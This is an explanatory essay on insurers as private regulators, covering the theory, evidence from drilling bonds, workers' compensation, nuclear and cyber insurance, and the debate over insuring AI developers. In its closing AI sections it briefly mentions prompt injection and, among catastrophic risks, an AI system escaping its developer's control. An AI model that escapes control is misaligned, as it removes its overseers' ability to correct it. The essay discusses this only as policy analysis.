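# Insurers as private regulators: the theory and its application to AI

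## The theory: how an insurer can act as a regulator

Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurance can reduce harm, because insurers price, monitor and direct the conduct of the people and firms they cover. Legal scholars and economists have debated it since the 1980s, mostly in relation to cars, factories, homes and pollution, and some have recently proposed applying it to companies that build and use artificial intelligence. It conflicts with a better-known claim in economics, that insurance makes people less careful. Each claim is true of some policies, and much of the theory is about what determines which effect a policy has.

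First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as fire damage to a house. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others for harm done to them. If a driver injures a cyclist, the driver's insurer pays the damages up to the policy limit and usually runs the legal defence too. Before selling either kind, the insurer decides whether to cover the applicant, at what price and on what conditions. This is called underwriting. Liability insurers supply nearly all the money that accident victims recover through American courts and settlements. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) estimates that they paid about $61 billion of the $65 billion recovered in 1990.

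### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive people have to take care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a policy covers every dollar of fire damage and costs the same whatever the owner does. The owner would pay for sprinklers but the insurer would get all the savings, so the owner has no financial reason to install them. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker 1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it for a mix of bad character and temptation and refused to cover people in whom they found it. From the 1960s, economists dropped the talk of character and turned the idea into a general result about incentives. Their usual remedy was to insure less, leaving part of every loss with the policyholder.

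Liability insurance makes this worry more serious, because the people who get hurt are not parties to the policy. The threat of paying damages is supposed to make firms careful, and insurance removes much of that threat. Shavell recounts that many Europeans in the early nineteenth century thought liability insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. Most countries now allow it, with some exceptions for deliberate wrongs, and commonly require drivers to carry it.

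### Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim

Two legal scholars, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, made the fullest case for the opposite view in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version that the Cato Institute published a year later. They argued that insurance can reduce moral hazard, and that insurers already do some of the work of safety agencies and courts, and sometimes do it better.

An insurer can act as a regulator partly because of the information it holds. It has to collect data on accidents and precautions to set its prices, and insurers pool much of that data through shared rating bureaus. Economic models of moral hazard usually assume that the policyholder knows more than the insurer. Ben-Shahar and Logue replied that a firm knows which precautions it has taken but often has little idea how much each one lowers the risk.

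Competition gives insurers a motive to use what they know. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Even without rivals, an insurer gains by preventing covered losses once the customer has paid the premium, because it keeps the money it would have paid in claims, while a government inspector has no comparable stake in the result.

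Parts of this theory predate Ben-Shahar and Logue. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) modeled how insurance changes the incentive to take care, depending on what insurers can observe. In 1986 Kenneth Abraham, a scholar of insurance law, coined "surrogate regulation" for the role that liability insurers were then taking on for toxic and environmental risks. Baker suggested that the main effect of moral hazard might be more control by insurers over their customers rather than more accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue added a task-by-task comparison of insurers with agencies and courts.

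### The tools

They listed eleven techniques, seven that work before a loss and four that work after it.

An insurer's most basic regulatory tool is the differentiated, or risk-based, premium, which rises or falls with each policyholder's expected losses. Ben-Shahar and Logue gave the example of Florida home insurers, which offer substantial discounts to owners who fit hurricane clips to the roof or storm shutters to the windows.

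Deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the policyholder, are useful where the insurer cannot see what the policyholder does. Shavell's example of partial cover shows how. A $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A policyholder with full cover skips it, because the insurer cannot see whether it was taken and so would not lower the premium. The fair premium is therefore $10,000. With only $60,000 of cover, the policyholder still has $40,000 at stake. The precaution then reduces the policyholder's expected loss by $1,200 (3% of $40,000), which is more than it costs. The insurer can work this out without inspecting anything, so it charges $4,200, which is 7% of $60,000.

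An insurer can also refuse to insure, which matters most where people need cover before they can do something else. Logue (2015) pointed out in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that most people cannot buy a house without a mortgage or get a mortgage without home insurance, so the insurer in effect decides who may own a house.

Coaching is closer to what people normally mean by regulation. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect a landfill's construction and waste disposal, and the engineers give the operator instructions when they find faults. Insurers spread private safety codes and standard devices in the same way. The Cato Institute version gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the buyer cannot charge those people for the benefit, so too few people would buy it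 on their own. An insurer that covers many cars gains part of that benefit, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for installing Lojack.

Insurers can also influence whole industries through safety testing and lobbying. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the ratings, and they have pushed for laws requiring airbags.

After a loss, the insurer's claims staff investigate and apply simple rules, such as presuming that a driver who runs into the car ahead was at fault. Insurers also try to limit losses by keeping the damage from growing, which is called mitigation. Environmental insurers, for example, control which contractors may carry out a clean-up. Exclusions are policy terms that remove a kind of loss from cover, so the policyholder bears all of it. Environmental policies generally cover sudden discharges but exclude gradual pollution,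 which the firm is likely to know about.

The last tool is rescission, which means cancelling a policy because the applicant misstated something important. Checking every application would be expensive, so insurers mostly accept the answers and look closely only when someone claims. A factory owner who falsely declared sprinklers may therefore have no cover after a fire. The threat of rescission keeps applicants honest cheaply, but it also gives insurers a reason to ask vague questions and exploit the answers. Ben-Shahar and Logue therefore wanted courts to punish insurers that act in bad faith.

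Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, found that almost all insurers price by risk, underwrite, design contracts and manage claims. Fewer offer loss-prevention services, the advice and inspections that most resemble a regulatory agency's work.

### Insurers compared with agencies and courts

An agency deciding whether to require sprinklers must weigh their cost against their benefit for a whole class of buildings. An insurer only has to estimate the benefit, which is how much sprinklers reduce expected losses. It takes that amount off the premium and lets each owner compare the discount with the cost of installation. Owners who can install sprinklers cheaply enough do so, and the others pay the full premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue described this as a menu instead of a mandate.

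A liability premium that tracks risk works like a tax on expected harm. Economists call a charge equal to the damage an activity imposes on others a Pigouvian tax, and a carbon tax is the usual example. The premium affects how much a firm does as well as how carefully it does it. For example, an oil shipper who pays by the gallon for expected spills will ship less. Governments can set such taxes too, but an agency that gets the figure wrong loses no money, whereas an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims.

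Insurers also turn vague legal standards into definite rules. Negligence law requires "due care", but a firm may learn what that meant only when a court rules after an accident. Its liability insurer has to judge what counts as due care earlier, and can give the firm a list of measures. These often go beyond what the state requires. For example, environmental insurers have offered discounts of up to 30% to firms that join private management schemes with audits and codes stricter than the legal minimum.

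### Liability comes first

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If a manufacturer is not liable for the injuries its product causes, its insurer has no liability risk to price. The losses then fall on the victims and their health and life insurers, who are poorly placed to reduce them. Health insurers do not track which power tools their members buy, and many sell cover to whole groups at one rate. A product-liability insurer, by contrast, examines an individual company's designs, quality controls and sales. Ben-Shahar and Logue took this as an argument for strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

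In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which also applies the theory to AI developers, Cristian Trout (2025) states that insurance can regulate only as far as liability extends. That liability must also be enforceable in practice. If victims cannot identify who harmed them, or suing would cost more than it would recover, the insurer expects to pay less than the real harm, and its premium will understate the danger.

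### One precaution, four firms

Suppose a firm's activity has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to others, and a precaution costing $40,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected annual harm from $200,000 to $100,000, so it is worth its cost. Assume strict liability, an insurer with no costs of its own, and a firm that minimises its expected costs.

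| Firm | Yearly saving to the firm from the precaution | Does it pay $40,000? |
|---|---:|---|
| Solvent, uninsured | $100,000 | Yes |
| $3 million in assets, uninsured | $30,000 | No |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, risk-based premium | $100,000 | Yes |

The second firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. A court may award $10 million, but the firm can lose only $3 million, and 1% of that is $30,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this in a formal model of accidents. Large companies can also be judgment-proof. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

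Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. An uninsured firm with assets below *h* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so spends too little. With full insurance at a flat premium, the firm minimises *x* alone and so spends nothing. If the premium equals *p(x)h*, the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, which is also best for society.

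Trout calls this gain a net regulatory effect, meaning a reduction in harm, compared with no insurance, that remains after accounting for moral hazard. Its size depends on what the firm would do uninsured. Moving from the second row of the table to the fourth cuts expected harm by $100,000 a year, which is a net regulatory effect. There is no such reduction between the first row and the fourth, because the solvent firm was already taking the precaution. Insurance therefore at best matches what liability achieves against a firm that can pay. The flat premium is also worse than the table shows. If the precaution had cost $25,000, the firm with $3 million would have bought it when uninsured, but not with full cover at a flat price.

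The first row assumes a firm that knows what the precaution is worth. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that many firms lack this information. A solvent firm that had overlooked the precaution might adopt it after seeing a $100,000 difference between two quotations. Trout accepts this kind of gain and adds that insurers might also correct for overconfident managers and competitive pressure. But if a firm is well informed and liability already works perfectly on it, the insurer has nothing to improve.

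The firm that most needs insurance has the least reason to buy it. Without insurance, the second firm faces an expected liability of $60,000 a year, which is 2% of $3 million. With full cover, it would pay a premium of $100,000 plus $40,000 for the precaution. Most of that premium would go towards damages that it could never have paid itself. Firms that dislike risk may still buy insurance, but Shavell showed that below some level of assets even they will not. This is the case for making insurance compulsory.

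A mandate need not cover the whole harm, because with $5 million of cover at a risk-based price, the precaution already lowers the premium by $50,000. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. When they cannot, the state may do better to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Compulsory insurance can still discourage activities that should not happen at all, since the premium makes a firm with few assets pay for expected harm it would otherwise ignore. But it can also shut out a firm that cannot afford the premium even though its activity is worthwhile.

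The firm's choice also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care owes nothing, so the $3 million firm would compare $40,000 for the precaution with $60,000 of expected liability, and would take the precaution even without insurance. A firm with less than $2 million would still decline. Shavell's general result is that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability.

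### The limits they conceded

Ben-Shahar and Logue accepted that some insurance creates moral hazard, that an insurer's interests can differ from society's, and that government alone must handle some risks, so they did not claim that insurers always regulate better.

Logue was more frank three years later, calling the favourable account "the most optimistic version" of the story. An insurer can raise the price or cancel the policy, but it cannot compel anyone, and a firm with no duty to insure may go without. Some insurers barely adjust premiums to conduct because finding out what each customer does costs too much, and this leaves their customers near the third row of the table. Because policies usually last a year, an insurer has little reason to care about losses that will surface after the customer has left. An insurer may also reduce claims without reducing harm, by teaching its customers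 to look careful to a court.

American tort law is another obstacle. In most states, an insurer that does a safety inspection badly can owe damages to the people who get hurt. Officials at several large insurers told Logue that this risk made them reluctant to get too involved in their customers' safety decisions, but he had no data to check their claim.

How much these limits matter is an empirical question, and the 2012 article offered mostly examples as evidence. Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed it for Jotwell that year, admired its bold argument but noted that some of its claims had not yet been tested. Abraham, whose phrase had helped launch the idea, later joined Daniel Schwarcz in arguing that insurers seldom reduce risk below what it would have been without insurance.

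## The record in other fields: when insurance has reduced harm and when it has not

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what people call regulation by insurance only limits the extra harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose a group of uninsured firms would cause 100 accidents a year. They buy liability insurance at a flat price, take less care and cause 130. The insurer then inspects them and adjusts their premiums, and the number falls to 110. The insurer has prevented 20 accidents, but there are still ten more than there would be without insurance. On this view, an insurer regulates only if it brings the number below 100. Examples of discounts and safety visits are therefore weak evidence unless someone compares losses with what they would have been without the insurance. Trout's concept of net regulatory effect is based on the same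 comparison.

Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers often pass this test. Competition can give insurers a reason to invest in safety, as Ben-Shahar and Logue argue, but it can also discourage them. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer the factory's owner a lower premium the next year and take the customer. Trout adds that the owner may even decide the factory no longer needs cover. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles among insurers' tools, since a deductible is the uninsured part of the loss. Trout partly agrees, but thinks that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

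In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat accept that each insurer gains in the short term by making its own customers safer. But they argue that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, because they need it to stay in business. Trout doubts this, because most of what insurers do already aims to reduce risk.

Nobody in the debate denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm. Abraham and Schwarcz allow that insurers who specialise in one field can be quite good at reducing it, but they disagree with the optimists about how often insurance has this effect.

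### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

The strongest evidence that insurance can pass the test comes from Texas. A driller who abandons a well without plugging it risks polluting the groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a small firm may do better to go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond, which only some had needed before. A firm could deposit its own assets or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the clean-up costs, up to a limit, if the firm goes out of business without paying them. Insurers set the price based on the firm's finances and safety record.

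The law's staggered start created a natural experiment. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended only on when the firm had first applied. Some firms therefore had to post bonds in March 2002 and others almost a year later, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the requirement's effects.

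About 6% of producers left the industry at once, according to an earlier version of the study in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). That was on top of the usual rate of exit, and raised it by almost 70%. The firms that left were mostly small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives the estimated share of firms that left each year, with years running from March to February:

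| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Production fell by almost 5% among the smaller firms that stayed once they had to hold a bond. Renewing a licence in the years before and after had no measurable effect on production, so the renewal was not the cause.

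Pollution fell too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the law and about three a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. This part of the evidence is somewhat weaker, because other things may also have changed between the years before the law and the years after. But a general improvement in the industry is an unlikely explanation, because large drillers, who could already pay for the damage they caused, broke the water protection rules about as often as before. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that part of the drop came from the worst small firms leaving the market.

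Boomhower's study answers Abraham and Schwarcz because it compares firms that had to buy insurance with similar firms that did not yet have to. It also suggests that insurers can reduce harm without supervising anyone. In Boomhower's model, an insurer that cannot tell how careful each firm is still prices out firms that were profitable only because someone else would pay for the damage. The remaining firms, however, become no more careful.

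Surety bonds are an easy case for the theory, though, because they pay only after a firm has gone out of business, so a firm that survives still pays for its own spills. An ordinary liability policy would cover those spills too, giving the firm less reason to take care. The bonds were also too small. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a working paper on Texas and three other states, which found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies.

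Other studies of pollution insurance have found mixed results. Trout interprets them as showing that insurance tends to reduce harm from rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but has at best a weak effect on small, frequent pollution and sometimes makes it worse.

### Workers' compensation and car insurance

Workers' compensation insurance pays for medical care and lost wages when employees get hurt at work. In many places, employers pay higher premiums if their claims cost more than the industry average and lower premiums if they cost less. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes this system, called experience rating, as a financial incentive to prevent injuries. Very small employers usually pay a standard rate instead, because they have too few claims to show much about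 how safe they are.

The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB, 2023) used more than a decade of data to compare employers that had just qualified for experience rating with others of similar size and industry that had not. After three years, the number of claims relative to payroll had fallen 17% more among the newly rated employers. Employers already in the system whose rating moved from a discount to a surcharge also became 5% less likely to have a claim in the third year.

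Experience rating can give employers a strong incentive to prevent accidents, but also to stop workers from reporting them. Neuhauser (2012) calculated that a single $3,700 claim could cost a small employer $12,000 in higher premiums over three years. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a page by advocates for injured workers in Ontario, argues that employers suppress claims and give the most dangerous jobs to temporary workers. Neuhauser estimated that extending experience rating to smaller employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and concluded that this was a real gain in safety. But the Californian figures behind that conclusion are counts of claims, so some of the fall could be in reporting.

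Even if every prevented claim was a prevented injury, the research would not meet Abraham and Schwarcz's test. Both groups of employers had insurance and differed only in how much their premiums responded to accidents. In terms of the earlier example, the research shows a fall from 130 towards 110, but it cannot show whether the result is below 100.

Insurers also did not bring about the change on their own. Neuhauser found that when no rule required experience rating, a small employer with a $10,000 claim paid about 0.5% above the standard premium, compared with 15.6% for an employer under the experience-rating formula. Neuhauser thought insurers were unlikely to close the gap unless the law required it.

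Car insurance shows a similar pattern. Jin and Vasserman studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and Trout reports that they became 30% safer when monitored. But Trout also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance. These findings can both be true, because monitoring may restore some of the care that drivers stop taking when they are insured.

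### Factory safety, crash tests and nuclear power

Supporters of regulation by insurance often rely on older and larger successes. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts several of them. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance business, though he did the research before joining it.)

In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injured workers, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Trout says workplace injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. But the new laws would have encouraged employers to take more care even without insurance, and the Depression and the Second World War changed who worked in factories and what they made. Without a group of similar employers who were liable but uninsured, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the inspectors.

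The case for car insurers' crash tests and airbag lobbying is stronger in one respect, because insurers clearly did the work. They began testing cars well before the federal safety agency did. No single driver had much reason to pay for such research, but insurers with 80% of the market between them could share the cost and recover much of it through lower claims. Trout says this contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But that period includes decades before the insurers' programme began after the war, and the fall also reflects better roads and medical care. Airbags became universal in new cars only after the government required them. Insurers deserve credit mainly for their research and lobbying.

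Private insurers would not cover the first commercial nuclear reactors, and utilities would not build them without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, specified who was liable, and promised government money for losses beyond the private cover. Insurers responded by forming a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge to the premium if the plant falls short. Its ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports.

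A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The government's 1975 Rasmussen report had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Unlike the government's experts, the insurers stood to lose money if they were too optimistic.

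The insurers may also have been right partly by accident, because premiums have to cover overheads and profit, and insurers generally charge extra for a new risk they do not understand. Unless the 1981 study removed all of that, its estimate would come out high whatever the insurers believed. An accurate estimate also does not make a reactor safer. Trout writes that critical incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and credits insurers with a substantial part of the decline. But the federal regulator and the industry's own safety institute were inspecting the same plants, and nobody has separated their effects. The insurers have also limited what they can lose. After inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than it was in 1957.

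### Terrorism and cyber attacks

Insurers have done much worse with risks they had not thought about. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Free cover could not have encouraged anyone to improve security. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The sudden loss of cover delayed construction projects, because banks often would not lend without terrorism insurance.

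Trout also cites COVID-19. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain risks reasonably well once they know they are covering them. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee these events either.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the main case against regulation by insurance. Insurers knew about the risk and had more than twenty years to learn how to reduce it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge their customers. A questionnaire could establish that a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but often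 not whether the company had set it up properly. Insurers that could not measure a company's risk mostly set its premium by its revenue or industry, so a company that spent money on security got little of it back in lower premiums. More accurate checks were possible, but insurers worried that customers would find them intrusive and go elsewhere. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have similar problems.

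In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation after a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards the company had, because the record could help someone sue. That leaves insurers without good data on which safeguards work. Trout accepts this criticism and says that lawyers have even prevented outside investigators from sharing findings with the attacked company. This may reduce what the insurer pays in damages without making its customer any harder to hack. Similarly, a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which Trout cites, found that insurers covering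 employers against discrimination claims mostly coached those employers to avoid lawsuits.

Trout disputes that insurers priced cyber risk badly overall. Two worldwide attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. He blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely on the pandemic, when staff suddenly had to work from home on poorly protected systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic. An insurer can also be profitable without making anyone safer, as long as it collects enough in total premiums. Trout himself says that little can be learned from these totals about whether insurers charged each company the right price.

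Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also largely agreed on which controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

It is still unclear whether this has reduced losses. Trout reports that premiums, and the share of them that insurers pay out, have both returned to roughly their pre-pandemic levels. A fall in successful attacks could explain this, but so could the end of the pandemic's disruption, and insurers also limit their payments through extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Separating these explanations would take more than industry totals. It would require a study like Boomhower's, comparing similar companies that had to adopt the controls at different times.

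### What the successes had in common

Insurance did the most good where firms had been ignoring the harm they might do to others, as the small Texas drillers had. Trout expects much less from insurance against minor product defects, because customers can often punish a careless manufacturer by buying something else.

Firms like the Texas drillers seldom buy insurance by choice, and the law required them to buy it, as it did nuclear power companies and employers. Requiring insurance also eases one of the problems Abraham and Schwarcz identify, because a customer that has become safer cannot drop it.

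An insurer can make firms more careful only if it can observe them, which is easier with a few large customers than with thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

It also matters who owns the insurer. Nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. The members keep the savings from having fewer accidents, and they have a reason to watch one another. A monopoly such as the nuclear pool can pay to make its customers safer without then losing them to a rival. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. He also warns that a monopoly insurer could keep its costs down by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often decide whether a firm was negligent by comparing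 it with the rest of its industry.

Strict liability removes that temptation. It also leaves lawyers less to argue about, so an insurer that wants to pay out less has more reason to prevent accidents. But claims have to arrive soon enough for insurers to adjust premiums in response. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the wave of lawsuits came decades later. By then, some of the firms that had exposed them no longer existed, and higher premiums could not prevent exposure that had already happened.

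## The case for using insurers to make AI safer, and the objections

Anat Lior (2022), a law professor at Drexel University, applied the theory to AI in *Insuring AI*. Scholars had spent years debating who should be liable when an AI system hurts someone, and Lior thought they had overlooked insurance. Liability rules settle who ought to pay, but insurance affects whether the victim gets the money and what the insured company has to do in return for coverage.

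Lior opposes creating a special insurance policy for AI, because AI systems mostly take over activities that people already insure, such as driving. Britain extended ordinary car insurance to self-driving cars in 2018. Lior prefers that approach to the new schemes for robots, including a compensation fund, that the European Parliament recommended in 2017. She would also extend existing no-fault schemes, which compensate victims regardless of who was to blame, to accidents involving AI. Victims would then know whom to claim from, and insurers could require companies to meet safety standards to keep their cover.

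She does not want to force every company that makes or uses AI to buy insurance. She expects most of the large ones to buy it anyway because they fear lawsuits, especially if courts impose strict liability. This seems optimistic, since in other fields the firms that most needed insurance seldom bought it by choice.

Lior concedes that insurance creates moral hazard and that some countries may not adopt it for AI. Insurers may also struggle to decide who should pay for coverage and how much, and exclusions may leave gaps in coverage. But she argues that earlier technologies raised the same problems and insurers adapted to them.

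Lior (2023), in *Innovating Liability*, described the history behind that reply. New technologies cause new kinds of harm, courts develop liability rules in response, and firms buy insurance, which lets them take the risk of developing the technology further. Sometimes firms buy insurance first, and its existence then influences the rules. One of her examples is British fire insurance during the Industrial Revolution. Insurers were used to small workshops, but factories put far more property at risk in one place. In the 1790s, fires in mills and warehouses often cost insurers more than they had collected in premiums. The insurers responded by gathering new information, adjusting their prices and influencing how owners built their mills.

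Those insurers learned by losing money on fires that were frequent and easy to see. AI insurers could learn about common accidents this way, but not about a disaster that has never happened. Lior says the supply of insurance depends on whether insurers can make a profit, what regulators do, and whether one event could trigger many policies at once. The last is a serious problem for AI because thousands of companies rely on the same few models. Lior wants regulators to make sure cover is available.

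### Premiums, audits, safeguards and claims

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can make most AI systems safer, and base much of their argument on the record of cyber insurance. The main reply comes from Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC combines insurance with its own safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves (Fortune, 2025). It therefore stands to gain if more businesses need such cover.

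To charge careful companies less, an insurer has to know what makes accidents more or less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff think this is feasible for self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide. But a company whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account may have no duty to report the mistake. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. The technology also changes so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

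Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, since every new risk starts without any. Insurers can red-team a live AI system, meaning they attack it to see how it fails, and this is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. They also already know the cost of some consequences, such as a copyright lawsuit. He takes the speed of change more seriously. Red-teaming can show that one system is easier to misuse than another, but it is less useful for estimating how often either will cause harm once customers are using it.

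Trout's more important reply is that even crude premiums can help. Suppose an insurer cannot judge how careful a company is, so it charges $1 for every thousand tasks the company's AI agents perform. A safeguard that halves the accident rate would not lower the premium, but doubling the number of tasks would double it, so the company has some reason not to deploy its agents where they do little good. Trout thinks this matters because competition pushes AI companies to deploy their products too fast and too widely.

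However, the effect depends on the price. Technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit for insurance against errors in their products, according to Trout. At those rates, a $100 million policy would cost at most about $3 million a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so a premium of that size would hardly slow it down.

Audits could give insurers better information, but they need technical experts whom most insurers do not employ. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect brokers and customers to press for light checks, as they did in cyber insurance. Trout wants AI insurers to monitor their customers continuously from the start, as cyber insurers eventually learned to do. Continuous monitoring would keep insurers' information more current, but it would not stop a rival insurer from winning customers by demanding less of them.

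Some American proposals would instead have AI model developers hire licensed private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers hiring the people who check them. A developer would normally choose its insurer too, but the insurer would have its own money at stake. That advantage is small if the policy limit is low, because the insurer would lose little by missing a serious danger.

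An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards, even if it cannot work out what each one is worth. Trout's example is protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Schwarcz and Wolff object that experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as testing and audits, so insurers may require the wrong things. Trout points out that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some basic controls. He suggests that AI insurers start by requiring a common safety standard, which is the kind of product his employer sells. But cyber insurers took about two decades to agree, and AI developers may replace their systems many times before AI insurers reach agreement.

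After an accident, an insurer could find out what went wrong and warn its other customers. But Schwarcz and Wolff fear that the insurer would hire lawyers to keep the findings out of court, and ask customers to adopt symbolic safeguards that would help them in a lawsuit. Trout agrees that the danger is real and thinks only the law can fix it, through disclosure rules and clearer liability. If an AI company had to pay for a catastrophe whether or not it had been careless, it would gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness, though it could still gain by hiding evidence that its system had caused the harm.

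Both sides therefore support California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff say that twenty years ago governments could have required companies to report cyber attacks, but assumed insurers would collect the data. They accept that regulators, too, will struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

A company already loses customers if its chatbot keeps inventing facts, so it has a reason to fix the problem without pressure from insurers. Trout therefore sees much more potential for insurers to reduce catastrophic risks, but Schwarcz and Wolff consider those risks especially hard to insure.

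### Why catastrophic risks are different

Trout argues that the companies building the most advanced AI models have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. These include an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, disabling critical infrastructure such as a power grid, or escaping its developer's control.

These companies are competing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. Preventing a rare disaster wins few customers, and it uses money and staff that could go into the next model. As evidence that the companies neglect safety, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence fits his account, but it doesn't show how much the companies should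 spend on safety.

Much safety research also benefits competitors, who can copy the results without paying for the work. An insurer that covered every major developer would have more reason to fund the research, because it would gain from fewer claims across all of them. Trout admits that such an insurer would probably not pay for entirely new ways of building AI that did nothing for its customers' existing products.

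The companies also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and one careless AI developer could do the same to its rivals. Each company would like the others to pay to prevent this. Good intentions would not be enough, because if many developers judge independently whether a powerful system is safe, the most overconfident one may release it. Trout thinks start-ups are especially likely to make this mistake. Insurers have more experience with rare disasters, and regulators require them to hold capital in case one happens.

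Trout found that insolvency mattered less than he had expected. He considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In his 2025 assessment, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise money from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown considerably since then. A much larger disaster could still bankrupt many developers.

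This finding makes the case for insurance harder to prove. In the standard theory, insurance improves safety because a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. With a very rich AI company, the insurer has the more difficult task of judging the danger better than the company does or getting rivals to cooperate.

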